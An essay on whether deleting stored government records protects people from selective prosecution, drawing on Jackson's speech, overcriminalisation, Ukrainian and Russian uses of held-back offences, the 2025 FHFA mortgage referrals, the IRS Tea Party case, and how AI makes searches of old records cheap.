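# Limits on keeping AI-searchable records as a safeguard against selective prosecution

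## Prosecutors' choice, broad laws and stored records

Selective prosecution means charging one person but not others who did the same thing, for a forbidden reason such as race, religion or political speech. People have long worried about it, but in recent decades governments have collected far more evidence about ordinary people, and searching it has become easier. Police forces, tax offices and road authorities keep footage, vehicle movements, payments and messages, sometimes for years. Artificial intelligence (AI) can transcribe this material, link it to a named person and check it against a list of offences. An official with access could therefore pick a person and then look for an offence.

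One proposed protection is a retention limit, which requires an agency to delete records after a set time unless a stated exception applies. Another is an access rule, which specifies who may search stored records, for what purpose and with whose approval. How much protection either offers depends partly on how prosecutors work and how much conduct the criminal law covers.

### Why prosecutors choose

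Prosecutorial discretion is the power to decide whether to charge someone, with which offence, and whether to drop the case or offer a plea bargain. Police and inspectors make similar choices earlier, when they decide whom to stop, investigate or refer. Lawyers call bias at that stage selective enforcement.

Robert H. Jackson's *The Federal Prosecutor* (1940) is the best-known account of prosecutors' discretion. Jackson gave it as a speech to the US Attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of each district, when he was US Attorney General. He told them that a prosecutor can have a citizen investigated, have the citizen's friends interviewed, put a one-sided case to a grand jury in secret, and drop the matter before the defence has had a hearing.

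Jackson accepted that prosecutors must choose their cases, because nobody could enforce every law. He said that ten times his department's staff would be too few to pursue every probable federal violation, and that a police force that strictly enforced the traffic laws "would arrest half the driving population on any given morning". He thought prosecutors should choose the cases with the most flagrant offence, the greatest public harm and the most certain proof. Some other countries give individual prosecutors less discretion, but their prosecutors still choose among cases. German law, for instance, requires prosecutors to act wherever they have sufficient evidence, but lets them drop minor cases.

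Jackson therefore warned that a prosecutor who must choose cases can also choose defendants. The law contains so many crimes that he has a fair chance of finding a technical violation by almost anyone. He can then work backwards, "picking the man and then searching the law books", or setting investigators on him, until he finds some offence. Jackson thought the people most at risk were those who hold the wrong political views, belong to an unpopular group or stand in the prosecutor's way.

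Jackson's remedy was good character. He told the prosecutors that a sense of fair play was perhaps the best protection against abuse, and that nobody could define it for those who lacked it. Lawyers still argue over whether that is enough. *The Federal Prosecutor in 1940 and in Hope Even Today* (The Jackson List, 2026) republished the speech with a comment by a Jackson scholar, who accuses the Justice Department's present leadership of acting on political and personal animus. The comment recommends an essay by Hagan Scotten, a former federal prosecutor, who argues that the speech, when prosecutors follow it, does more good than departmental rules. That is probably right, but the speech gives no protection against a prosecutor who ignores it.

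Severino (2026), in *From Tool to Weapon*, argues for the opposite remedy from the other side of politics. Roger Severino works for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and objects to the Biden administration's cases against anti-abortion protesters. He told a House subcommittee that electing better officials cannot be the whole answer, because their successors inherit the same powers, and he wants Congress to reduce those powers. Retention limits also constrain officials whatever their character, but they do so by reducing the evidence officials can use, without changing the criminal code.

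### How the law came to cover so much

No one knows how many federal crimes the United States has. In *Count the Code*, Canaparo, McLaughlin and colleagues (2022) ran a text-analysis program over the federal statutes and found that 1,510 sections created at least one crime as of 2019, up from 1,111 in 1994. Because one section can create several crimes, they estimated the total number of crimes in the statutes at 5,199. That total excludes state crimes and crimes defined as breaking a federal regulation. Severino repeats an old estimate of 300,000 regulatory crimes but concedes that no agency knows the number. His examples include selling a toy marble across state lines without a label that identifies it as a marble. He adds that many regulatory offences require no guilty intent, so a person can commit one without knowing that the rule exists.

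In May 2025 President Trump ordered every federal agency to list these offences, and the Department of Justice's *Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026) names 62 in the department's own regulations. That small number does not refute the big estimate, because the department writes few regulations and told its staff to give priority to offences that it had enforced, had threatened to enforce or meant to enforce. The department also set out what its prosecutors will weigh before charging a regulatory crime, including the harm done and whether the person knew that the conduct was unlawful. These instructions guide prosecutors' discretion, and a later attorney general can rewrite them.

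Legislatures keep adding crimes and seldom repeal any. In *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, the legal scholar William Stuntz (2001) traced this to the incentives of legislators and prosecutors. Legislators want to show voters that they have acted against whatever crime is in the news, and creating a new offence is an easy way to do it. They can draft it broadly because they expect prosecutors to leave trivial cases alone, so voters rarely see the harm that broad laws can do. Where several offences cover the same act, prosecutors can pick the one that is easiest to prove, or threaten all of them together until the defendant pleads guilty. Judges might resist, but they have little power to rewrite a statute. The people harmed by broad laws are mostly defendants, who have little influence in legislatures.

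Stuntz concluded that criminal codes are a poor guide to who goes to prison and mainly empower prosecutors, whom he called the system's "real lawmakers". In a reply to a critic, Stuntz (2002) separated two features of American criminal law. It is broad, covering far more conduct than most people would expect, and deep, allowing a dozen or more charges for a single incident. The breadth makes a search of someone's past likely to find an offense, which the depth makes more threatening.

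Federal prosecutors ignore most of these statutes and spend their time on a few familiar kinds of case, so some scholars think the alarm is overdone. Most of the code does little harm from day to day. But this is less reassuring about selective prosecution, because when an offence is rarely enforced, almost everyone who commits it goes free, and the one person an official does charge has by definition been singled out.

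### Three felonies a day

A popular claim about broad criminal laws is that everyone commits three felonies a day, a felony being a serious crime that can bring more than a year in prison. The slogan comes from the title of a book by the defence lawyer Harvey Silverglate (2011), *Three Felonies A Day*, whose publisher says that the average professional goes to sleep unaware of having likely committed several federal crimes that day. The economist David Henderson (2019), who admires the book, checked every page and found nothing to support the title. He guessed that the number was closer to three a month, but gave no evidence for that. A reader pointed out that the book's introduction calls the claim "only a slight exaggeration", a qualification the publisher's blurb omits.

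Not all the cases in *Three Felonies a Day* concern everyday life. The criminal-defence blog Simple Justice noted in *Book Review Three Felonies a Day or Not* (2009) that the first is about the mayor of Hialeah, Florida, who accepted land from a developer eager to please him. Fawbush reports in *Do People Really Commit Three Felonies Per Day?* that no rigorous study supports the figure of three felonies a day.

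Douglas Husak, a philosopher of law at Rutgers University, made a more careful claim, estimating that 70 per cent of American adults have at some time committed a crime that could lead to imprisonment. Jon Greenberg (2014), in *Watch out, 70% of us have done something that could put us in jail*, checked the estimate for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Husak explained that he was counting acts for which the law permits imprisonment, whether or not any court would impose it. For example, a wife who carries her husband's prescribed painkillers to him in bed is technically dispensing a controlled substance without a licence. He then added illegal drug use. A 2012 survey found that over half of every age group born after 1950 had used illegal drugs, or about 37 per cent of everyone over 20.

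The remainder of the 70 per cent figure is a matter of judgement. Sonja Starr of the University of Michigan pointed to 112 million self-reported episodes of drunk driving in a single year, some by the same drivers. David Gray of the University of Maryland thought 70 per cent too low, while Robert Weisberg of Stanford called the number unknowable but plausible. Laurie Levenson of Loyola Law School objected that the figure exaggerates how many people run a real risk of prosecution, and Greenberg agreed that the risk is extremely low for most of these crimes. Levenson's objection holds for people whom no official has reason to single out, but it applies less to someone an official already dislikes.

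Newer surveys of particular offences also find that lawbreaking is common. SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health*, from the federal agency for drug abuse and mental health, puts past-year users of illicit drugs at 69.8 million, or 24 per cent of people aged 12 or over. Of these, 61.6 million used marijuana, which many states now allow adults to buy, so states could charge considerably fewer people. AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, found that about half of drivers had gone 15 miles an hour over the limit in the past month, which is close to Jackson's remark about half the driving population, and that 37 per cent had read messages while driving.

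There is good evidence that most adults have committed some infraction, meaning any punishable breach of a rule, from a parking offence to a felony, whether or not anyone pursues it. The evidence that most have committed a serious crime is much weaker. This difference matters because a hostile official will not silence many people with a speeding fine. Someone can still lose a licence or a job over a minor charge, though, and Severino argues that a federal indictment does damage even when it ends in acquittal.

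### The life of a record

An infraction is hard to use against someone years later if there is no record of it. Suppose a city puts cameras on a main road to study congestion, and one photographs a car doing 45 in a 30 zone. Collection is the first point at which a rule could limit such records. European data protection law has a principle of data minimisation, under which organisations should collect no more personal data than their purpose needs. Counting traffic does not require number plates, so the city could leave them unrecorded and would have none to delete later.

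This city does record them. The photograph goes to a server with the place, time and speed, and nobody sends a fine. The retention limit applies to this stored file. Under a thirty-day limit, the file is deleted after thirty days unless an exception applies or a court case triggers a legal hold, a duty to preserve records that suspends ordinary deletion.

Software reads the plate in the photograph, matches it to the registered owner and files the sighting with others linked to that owner. The photograph is then an AI-indexed record, meaning that software has linked it to a person and made it searchable by meaning. Some of this linking already happens. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the FBI has AI systems that follow vehicles across places and times and connect them with people or investigations. Indexing also produces derived data, such as a note that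 the owner often speeds on this road. If the retention limit covers only photographs, the note can be kept after they are deleted.

Two years later the owner leads a campaign against the mayor, and an official types in the owner's name. This is a look-back search, a search of stored records for past conduct made after someone has chosen the person. The access rule applies at this point. It may require a predicate (facts the official must have before searching), a judge's approval, or only a log that an auditor will read. If the search goes ahead, the official can send the result to a prosecutor or a newspaper, or keep it on file. By then neither rule does much to limit how the result is used. The remaining limits are the limitation period, which is the time after an offence within which the state must bring charges, and whatever a court will do about a biased prosecution.

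A retention limit takes effect before anyone knows who the target will be, while an access rule applies when a target already exists and depends on someone being willing to enforce it against a colleague or a superior.

How much a time limit protects a person depends on how often their infractions are recorded. Suppose a driver commits six a year and cameras catch one in ten, so 0.6 a year are recorded. If these occur at random, the chance that records going back *T* years hold at least one is 1 − e^(−0.6*T*). That is about 5 per cent with thirty days of records, 45 per cent with one year and 95 per cent with five. The inputs are invented, but any steady rate gives a curve of this shape. Rates from different sources add up. If payments, messages and location data together record six infractions a year, thirty days of records have a 39 per cent chance of holding at least one. The more kinds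 of record an agency can search together, the shorter the limit has to be to give the same protection.

Retention limits do not stop an official from choosing a target and then starting to watch them. The prosecutor Jackson described could always put investigators to work on a target, and prosecutors still can, though this takes staff and time that a search of old files does not.

### The argument for retention limits

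The case for retention limits as a protection against selective prosecution rests on five premises:

1. Most people have committed infractions.
2. Stored records show many of those infractions.
3. AI makes them cheap to find, for any person an official cares to name.
4. Courts rarely stop a biased choice of target.
5. Deleting the records removes the material that such a choice needs.

Therefore retention limits are a safeguard against selective prosecution.

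Later sections test each premise. The second is doubtful for some of the most common offences, such as sharing prescription painkillers at home, because nobody films them. Outsiders can judge the third only in part. FedScoop reports in *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) that the bureau has 139 approved uses of AI, more than double the number in its public inventory. The fifth fails if a copy or summary remains after the original is deleted. Even if all five hold, the conclusion leaves open how much harm deletion does. The harm may be serious, because the file that would convict a campaigner of speeding might also prove that the mayor's driver was speeding.

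## Keeping offences in reserve as a means of pressure

An official who finds a record of the mayor's critic speeding can keep it and let the critic know it exists. A held-back infraction is one that officials know of, or could find in their records, and leave unpunished while keeping the option to act. It can be more useful than a conviction, because the threat can last for years and a conviction would end it.

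Turning an infraction into pressure usually takes four steps. Officials first tolerate the breach, which is easiest when a rule is so strict or confusing that nearly everyone in a trade breaks it. They record it, or an agency already has it in files kept for another purpose. The offender then learns, or begins to suspect, that officials could prove it. For example, a tax inspector might mention a discrepancy and then drop the subject. Finally, officials take no action as long as the offender cooperates. If a businessman then gives money to the opposition, the inspector comes back and recommends charges.

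Everything the inspector does at the end can look lawful, because the businessman did commit the offence, the evidence is sound and a court may convict him after a fair trial. The abuse is in the reason for choosing him. That reason may exist only in the inspector's mind or in a spoken order from a superior, so a person facing such a threat has little evidence of it to show a judge or a journalist.

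### The blackmail state in Ukraine

In a 2001 article, the political scientist Keith Darden described Ukraine under Leonid Kuchma, president from 1994 to 2005, as a "blackmail state". In his account, Ukraine's leaders let officials and businesspeople enrich themselves illegally, had the tax administration and the security service gather evidence of it, and prosecuted those who disobeyed. Darden argued that this corruption, usually explained by the state being too weak to stop it, also gave the president a hold over people he could not have controlled through the law or their salaries.

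Threats of this sort seldom leave evidence, but Darden could draw on secret recordings of Kuchma's conversations. Human Rights Watch recounts that the Socialist leader Oleksandr Moroz revealed them in November 2000. In one that Darden used, from before the 1999 presidential election, Kuchma discusses with the head of the tax administration how to get votes from the countryside. The plan is to tell the heads of collective farms that the authorities have enough material to jail them, and that they can avoid this by delivering the vote. Kuchma said someone had doctored the recordings. The US government later judged one excerpt, about a proposed sale of radar to Iraq, to be genuine, but that does not prove the rest is genuine.

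Riabchuk's Ukrainian-language article *Peculiar strength of a «weak state»* (2018) traces the system to the first years of independence, when institutions that had always taken direction from the Communist Party stopped working without it. Blackmail got them working again. Riabchuk thinks it was effective mainly at raising revenue and at repression, and that it delayed the reforms Ukraine needed.

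The system also broke down when Kuchma was leaving office. Officials rigged the 2004 election for his preferred successor, Viktor Yanukovych, but the Supreme Court annulled the result after mass protests. People obey a threat of prosecution only while they expect the person making it to stay in power, and by then many of Kuchma's former dependants were looking for a new patron.

Yanukovych won the presidency in 2010. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *The "Blackmail State" Re-Emerges in Ukraine* reports that the chairman of the Supreme Court, Vasyl Onopenko, then chose not to stand for re-election, and that Ukrainian experts attributed this to a deal in which the authorities dropped criminal charges against his daughter. The claim is plausible but unproven, since judges retire and prosecutors drop weak cases for many reasons. openDemocracy describes similar pressure on businessmen, who had to give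 the authorities money and political support or testify against their opponents.

### Suspended punishment in Russia

Alena Ledeneva, a sociologist at University College London, found a related arrangement in Russia and called it "suspended punishment". Russian laws, especially on tax and business in the 1990s, were so burdensome and contradictory that few firms could obey them all and survive. People broke them with tacit permission, which the authorities could withdraw at any moment by applying the written law. Ledeneva relied largely on interviews with Russians who took part in these practices. The interviews are good evidence of how insiders understood the rules, but they cannot show how many prosecutions had a hidden motive.

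In a summary of her work for the consultancy Montrose Associates (2007), Ledeneva described two practices that support the arrangement. One is *kompromat*, the use of compromising material as potential blackmail. The other is *krugovaia poruka*, which she defined as "collusion which renders everyone guilty". If everyone in an office has taken a share of the same money, nobody can safely report a colleague.

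The Russian journalist Maxim Trudolyubov (2018) adds that the threat of prosecution works better when nobody is sure what will trigger it. People who do not know what will get them prosecuted will probably be more cautious. *A Game with Unknown Rules* contrasts the prosecution of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, whose purpose was plain, with those of the theatre director Kirill Serebrennikov and the former economics minister Alexei Ulyukayev. No one could say for certain what either man had done to provoke his prosecution, and Trudolyubov thought such cases shaped how members of the elite behaved.

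Suspended punishment does not need a president giving orders, as in Darden's blackmail state, because officials at every level find it convenient to have offences they can use. It can also suit the people who break the rules. Ledeneva told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that Russians back what works for them, which in Russia is informal governance. Barsukova and Ledeneva (2018) note in *Concluding remarks to Volume 2*, an essay in an encyclopaedia of informal practices, that every country has such practices.

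Retention limits would have done little to protect a Ukrainian farm chairman or a Russian shopkeeper. Both broke the rules every year, so the authorities could always gather new evidence. Deletion helps more when the person has since stopped breaking the rules.

### Leniency, plea bargains and ordinary blackmail

Officials leave most infractions alone for innocent reasons, so an unpunished offence is not in itself a sign of pressure. A police officer who lets a driver off with a warning has finished with the matter and does not care how the driver votes. Some leniency comes with conditions. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, for instance, a prosecutor files charges against a company and drops them after a few years if the company reforms. The agreement is in writing, has an end date and mostly concerns the conduct that broke the law. Someone under the pressure that Darden described has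 no written agreement and no date when the threat ends. The demand is also for something that the law leaves people free to refuse, such as support for the president.

A plea bargain is also an exchange made under threat, and Stuntz showed how much prosecutors can strengthen that threat by piling up charges. But a plea bargain follows a formal accusation, the defendant normally has a lawyer, and a judge must accept the plea, which settles the case. Bargaining is harder to distinguish from keeping offences in reserve when prosecutors offer leniency in return for testimony. To an outsider, a Ukrainian businessman who testified under pressure against an opposition politician would have looked much like an ordinary cooperating witness.

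A victim of private blackmail can go to the police, and the blackmailer loses leverage once the secret is out. But an official who threatens prosecution may be a police officer, which makes the threat harder to report. Prosecuting one person also gives everyone else with a similar file more reason to believe the threat.

### Why the threat can work without a trial

The pressure on a person depends on how much more likely officials are to act if that person defies them. If *p* is the chance that officials pursue a loyal offender, *q* is the chance that they pursue a disloyal one, and *H* is the harm that the pursuit would do, the pressure is roughly (*q* − *p*) × *H*.

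Suppose a builder once underreported his income, and an investigation would cost him $200,000 in legal fees and lost contracts even if a jury acquitted him. His chance of being investigated is 1 in 1,000 if he keeps quiet and 1 in 4 if he campaigns against the governor. The pressure on him is 0.249 × $200,000, or $49,800, and he will give up campaigning unless it is worth more than that to him. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows why trials matter so little here. Most of *H* can come long before a verdict, through legal bills, a lost job or bad publicity.

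If officials prosecuted every offender, or none, *p* and *q* would be equal and there would be no pressure, however harsh the penalty. A harsh law that officials enforce evenly deters people from breaking it but gives nobody a way to pressure them afterwards. Rarely enforced laws are the useful ones for applying pressure.

A retention limit works by lowering *q*, but the builder acts on what he believes *q* to be. If an official bluffs about a file that the agency deleted years ago, and the builder has no way to check, the threat works as well as before. Deletion may therefore not reduce the builder's fear unless someone outside the agency can verify it.

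### The mortgage referrals

The closest recent American test concerns home loans. Lenders usually charge less for a mortgage on a borrower's main home than for one on a holiday house or a rental. Knowingly lying about living in the home to get the better terms can be a federal crime. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that back most American mortgages. Bill Pulte, a Trump appointee, has been the agency's director since March 2025 and has also made himself chairman of both companies.

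Pulte referred four well-known people to the Justice Department in 2025. In April he wrote to the attorney general about Letitia James, the New York attorney general, who had won a civil fraud judgment against Trump. According to Fortune (2025), his letter cited "media reports" that she had falsely listed a Virginia house as her principal home. In May he accused Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, of falsifying bank documents and property records, according to The MortgagePoint's *Sen. Schiff Under Investigation for Mortgage Fraud*. He referred Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in August, and Eric Swalwell, a California congressman, in November over a house in Washington. Inman's *Pulte Refers A Fourth Dem For Alleged Mortgage Fraud* (2025) describes the Swalwell referral, based on NBC's reporting. All four denied wrongdoing.

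The best public evidence of how the searches ran is Fannie Mae's memo to Pulte, *Occupancy Misrepresentation by Adam Schiff* (2025). On 12 May the company's financial crimes unit received a demand from the FHFA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, for the loan file on one property and for "all other loans associated with Adam B. Schiff". A tip about the first house might have prompted the demand, but only his name linked the other loans, so that part was a look-back search. The investigators concluded that he had apparently misdescribed a Maryland house as his primary residence in a 2009 refinancing, sixteen years earlier.

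Pulte says in his defence that he is rooting out mortgage fraud, whoever commits it. Borrowers do lie about where they live, and a regulator who finds evidence of a crime ought to pass it on, even if the suspect holds public office.

The choice of whom to refer is harder to defend. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in September 2025 that three members of Trump's cabinet, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, Sean Duffy and Lee Zeldin, had each taken out primary-residence mortgages on more than one home. It later reported that Trump had done the same with two Florida houses in the 1990s. Experts told ProPublica that such arrangements are often legal. The reports show that people on the president's own side had similar paperwork, yet no referral of the three cabinet members has become public. This does not clear Cook or Schiff, since each case depends on what the borrower told the lender and intended.

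The crackdown defence is also hard to reconcile with Pulte's treatment of the people who investigate mortgage fraud. A letter from leading Democrats, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), credits the inspector general's office with more than 1,270 criminal convictions since 2011. Pulte's agency has now cut that office's 2027 budget to $20 million, against a request for $57.6 million. *Housing finance agency chief moves to slash watchdog's budget* (Newhouse, 2026) reports the office's warning that this would effectively end its criminal investigations.

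### What became of the cases

Only James has faced charges. Career prosecutors thought the case against her was weak, and in September 2025 Trump pushed out the US attorney in eastern Virginia, Erik Siebert, for declining to indict, as the ABA Journal reported. His replacement was Lindsey Halligan, a former White House aide who had never worked as a prosecutor. Two weeks after her appointment, she obtained an indictment for bank fraud and false statements to a lender. In November, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2025) threw out the charges because the judge found Halligan's appointment unlawful. It did not decide whether James was guilty or what the government's motive was.

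Prosecutors then went back to a grand jury in Norfolk, which refused to indict. A second grand jury, in Alexandria, refused in December, according to the ABA Journal. The Justice Department has appealed against the dismissal. At the hearing in September 2026, two of the three judges seemed to agree that the faulty appointment had doomed the case, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*. James's lawyers also allege that Pulte belonged to a "Trump-directed quartet" that engineered the indictment, according to filings quoted in Inman's *DoJ Whiffs in Third Attempt to Indict Trump Nemesis* (2025). No court has ruled on this allegation, and the legal tests for such claims are hard to meet.

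Schiff's case stalled earlier, and he has not been charged. Polantz and Judd of CNN reported that prosecutors in Maryland were reluctant to charge him while Ed Martin, a Trump loyalist at the Justice Department, pressed for an indictment. The department later examined whether Pulte had improperly shared information about the investigation, according to *LOL* (2026), a commentary from the left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo.

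Swalwell sued Pulte in November 2025, claiming that Pulte had obtained and used Swalwell's private mortgage records in breach of privacy law, to punish him for criticising Trump (Herszenhorn, 2025). The suit might have forced the agency to explain how it came to open his file. But in March 2026 both sides agreed to drop it without giving a reason, and National Mortgage News' *Swalwell drops Pulte suit while FHFA fraud probes stall* found no news of the investigation itself.

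Cook's case shows most clearly how an accusation can do harm without a charge. The president can remove a Fed governor only "for cause", but this does not require a conviction. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was firing her, saying she had declared two properties her primary residence in 2021. Her lawyers call this an "inadvertent error" and point out that she described one of them as a vacation home in other documents. In June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay in office but added that Trump could try again if he gave her notice and a chance to respond. In October he set up a "committee of inquiry" to do so (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*). Cook refused in November to appear before it. Her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made (ABC News, 2026, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House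 hearing*), and officials have warned that the committee may hold her absence against her.

If the threat of dismissal was meant to change how Cook voted, it failed. Trump wanted lower interest rates, but in September 2026, after a year under that threat, she joined a unanimous vote to raise them. Unlike the farm chairmen of rural Ukraine, she had good lawyers, a secure post and a court order.

### Punishment or leverage?

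The four referrals differ from Darden's model because Pulte did not keep the allegations in reserve. They became public within days or weeks, and someone the government has already accused has less reason to keep quiet. On the public evidence, the referrals look more like retaliation than blackmail. They could still frighten other people with irregularities in their mortgages into silence, though those people would not usually say so.

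An allegation involving Todd Blanche comes closer to the model. Blanche, now attorney general, was deputy attorney general in 2025, when he and Pulte clashed over the mortgage investigations. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that Pulte had looked at Blanche's mortgages too. *Bill Pulte Scrutinized Mortgages of Todd Blanche* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the newspaper's account that some officials believed Pulte was collecting information on Blanche and others to "pressure them to more quickly pursue the investigations". If they were right, Pulte was seeking leverage over an ally, much as Kuchma did.

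The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from unnamed people and some of it is their beliefs about Pulte's motives. Talking Points Memo noted that Pulte denies, through a lawyer, that he examined Blanche's mortgage. Both agencies called the story an attempt to divide the two men. The Justice Department added that Blanche has one mortgage of his own and co-signed a loan for his son, which would be little basis for a threat.

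### Who checks the searches

Deletion is a limited remedy for mortgage files, because a lender needs the file for as long as the loan runs, often thirty years. American counties also publish many mortgage deeds, which journalists can use to check a cabinet member's houses. No workable retention limit would have removed James's paperwork by 2025. An access rule could have helped with the private part of the file by requiring a stated reason before anyone pulled every loan under a politician's name.

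The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Fannie Mae's ethics and internal investigations group had been examining complaints that senior officials improperly told employees to get the mortgage documents of James and others. The company had removed members of the group shortly before. The timing is suspicious but does not prove why they lost their jobs. Pulte ousted the acting inspector general, Joe Allen, the same month.

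The FHFA's dispute with its watchdog has since become more open, but it does not directly concern the referrals. In October 2026 the inspector general's office sent Congress a report that accused the agency of "unprecedented" obstruction. According to Taylor and Prentice (2026), in *Trump appointee Bill Pulte’s housing agency obstructed watchdog, report says*, it describes refusals to hand over records for at least three reviews of how the agency supervises Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and other lenders. The agency calls the accusation incorrect and says its staff answered 56 document requests for just three recent reviews. It also defends the budget cut, saying the office had asked for nearly nine times what the average federal watchdog gets. The office could lose up to 80 per cent of its staff because of the cut. Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Slashes IG Office That Investigated Him* (2026)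 suggests the cut was retaliation, because the office had taken part in an investigation of Pulte, but nobody has proved that motive either.

The inspector general was also an awkward guardian of these files, since the demand for Schiff's loan files went out in that office's name. A watchdog with access to all records can be used to search back through a person's past.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, is examining whether the FHFA misused federal authority and resources in gathering evidence against James and others. Eight Democratic senators requested the inquiry, and the office expects to finish in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Kingsley and Baynes (2026), in *FHFA watchdog accuses Pulte of ‘unprecedented’ obstruction*. Its findings should provide more detail than any leak so far about who asked for which files, and when.

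No public evidence shows that AI tools chose any of the names. Pulte wrote about James in April 2025, and the demand for Schiff's loans went out on 12 May, both before Fannie Mae announced its AI fraud-detection unit at the end of that month. The accusations against Cook and Swalwell came later, so the dates don't rule out AI in their cases. Asked in September 2025 how he had come to accuse Cook, Pulte answered, "I'm not going to explain our sources and methods", as quoted in a news forum post by LampLighter (2026), *Trump to Probe Allegations of Mortgage Fraud by Fed Gov Cook*. All four are among the president's best-known opponents, so they could easily have been chosen without AI.

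### The Tea Party applications

Conservatives made a similar complaint about the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, under President Obama. From 2010 many new groups in the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, applied for tax-exempt status. Groups with that status may do only limited political work, so the IRS had a legitimate reason to scrutinise the applications. Staff in its Cincinnati office chose which ones to examine partly by name, picking out "Tea Party", "Patriots" and "9/12".

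The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration confirmed this in May 2013. Of 298 applications that the IRS had set aside for political review, 96 came from groups with one of those three terms in their names. By December 2012 the IRS had approved 108 of the 298 and denied none, but 160 had been open for between 206 and 1,138 days. Of the groups that received follow-up questions, more than half got unnecessary ones, and 27 were asked about their donors.

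Why this happened remains in dispute. Many Republicans saw a campaign against the president's opponents. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation in 2015 without charges, after finding mismanagement but no evidence that political bias drove it. In 2017 the IRS apologised to groups that had sued, and another inspector general's report found that staff had also selected groups with words such as "Progressive" and "Occupy" in their names. That weakens the claim of a one-sided plan, though conservative groups made up much of the early list and waited a long time. The evidence is incomplete because a computer crash destroyed emails of Lois Lerner, the official in charge of tax-exempt groups, and IRS employees later erased backup tapes that may have held copies.

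The Tea Party groups needed a decision from the IRS, and withholding it burdened them without any charge or hearing. They had not committed an offence that officials could hold in reserve. Staff began with a political label and needed only a spreadsheet and a few search words to select the groups. Critics say Pulte similarly began with a list of opponents, though his agency went into old loan files, while the IRS was sorting applications it had already received. In the tax case, the watchdog kept its funding and published its findings while some applicants were still waiting.

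## What AI changes about searching old records

The mortgage referrals and the delays to the Tea Party applications could both have happened without AI. An official with a grudge may well spend weeks searching a senator's files, but few would spend that long on a café owner who complains at council meetings, even if records somewhere show that she broke a rule. AI makes the biggest difference to people like her because it removes most of the work of searching.

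### How files become searchable for offences

Much of what governments store is sound, pictures or scanned paper, so searching it starts with transcription. Suppose the café owner once rang the licensing office about a noise complaint and mentioned that she "had sixty in on Friday". The office recorded the call and nobody listened to it again. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text. Similar software can read a handwritten form or describe what a camera filmed.

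The next step is to link each entry to a person. Older systems do this by matching identifiers that two databases share, such as a name or a phone number. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a July 2026 article on the law and policy site Just Security, gives the example of FALCON-SA, a Palantir tool that US immigration officers have used to connect government and commercial records. Language models, the software behind chatbots, can also identify people from the content and style of their writing. In studies the article cites, models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and re-identified some people in interviews stripped of identifying details. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Antoin O Lachtnain, director of the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland, describes the mobile phone as a skeleton key because it connects its owner's face, bank card, car and social media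 accounts.

Software then indexes the text by meaning. It converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts a search query the same way and ranks the passages by how similar their lists are to the query's. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|), which is close to 1 for passages about the same thing and much lower for unrelated ones. A search for "overcrowding" can therefore find the café owner's call, although she never used the word.

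Finally, an official gives a language model the entry and the text of a rule, and asks whether the entry shows a breach. The café's licence allows fifty people, so the model flags the call. A more careful check would split the rule into its elements and look for words in the record that prove each one. It would show that the call doesn't prove a breach, because she may have meant sixty customers over the whole evening. Many offences also require knowledge or intent, which a payment record or a photograph seldom shows. The result is a list of leads, most of which would need more work before a prosecutor could use them, but one lead may be enough for an official who only wants a reason to send an inspector.

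An official does not need to start with a name. According to Just Security, studies have found that language models can infer people's politics from text that never states them, so an analyst could ask a model who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against immigration raids or organise an anti-abortion rally. The official could then run a look-back search on everyone the model named.

### What the reading costs

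Suppose five years of one person's records come to 2 million words. At 250 words a minute, a human reader would need 133 hours to read them, which would cost about $5,300 at $40 an hour. A language model that costs $1 per million words could read the same file for $2. For a city of a million people, the total would be $5.3 billion with human readers and $2 million with the model. These prices are invented, but even if the model cost a hundred times as much, reading one file would cost $200.

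Before language models existed, intelligence agencies were already combining people's movements and contacts on platforms such as Palantir's Gotham. But analysts had to sort the information into categories such as name and phone number before they could use it, while a language model can work directly from reports, transcripts and posts. David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that it used to be computationally impractical to build profiles of millions of Americans, which is a little too strong given what agencies could already do.

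The expense of investigations has also protected people who commit petty offences. O Lachtnain points out that a murder may justify dozens of detectives and months of data analysis, while a stolen bicycle gets almost nothing, even when cameras and phone records would identify the thief. He takes seriously the argument that using AI to enforce every law against everyone could be fairer. Equal enforcement would also end the hold over people that Darden described in Ukraine.

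AI search probably will not lead to every offence being punished, because the justice system lacks the capacity. O Lachtnain notes that courts have large backlogs and prisons are overcrowded. If software finds a hundred times as many offences and courts can hear no more cases than before, officials will have to leave nearly all of them unpunished, which would create a much larger stock of offences held back from prosecution.

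### Fannie Mae's ten-second test

One of the best-known claims about the time saved comes from Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, which launched a Crime Detection Unit with Palantir in May 2025. In its announcement, the company promised "speed and precision never before seen in the U.S. housing market" but gave no figures (Fannie Mae, 2025). Priscilla Almodovar, then its president and chief executive, supplied them at a press event.

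In Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae partnership with Palantir will use AI technology*, Almodovar said that the company had given Palantir four loan files from a fraud case involving one broker and doctored financial statements. The company's investigators had needed 60 days to find the fraud in two of the files, while Palantir's software took 10 seconds. News reports summarized this as seconds versus two months.

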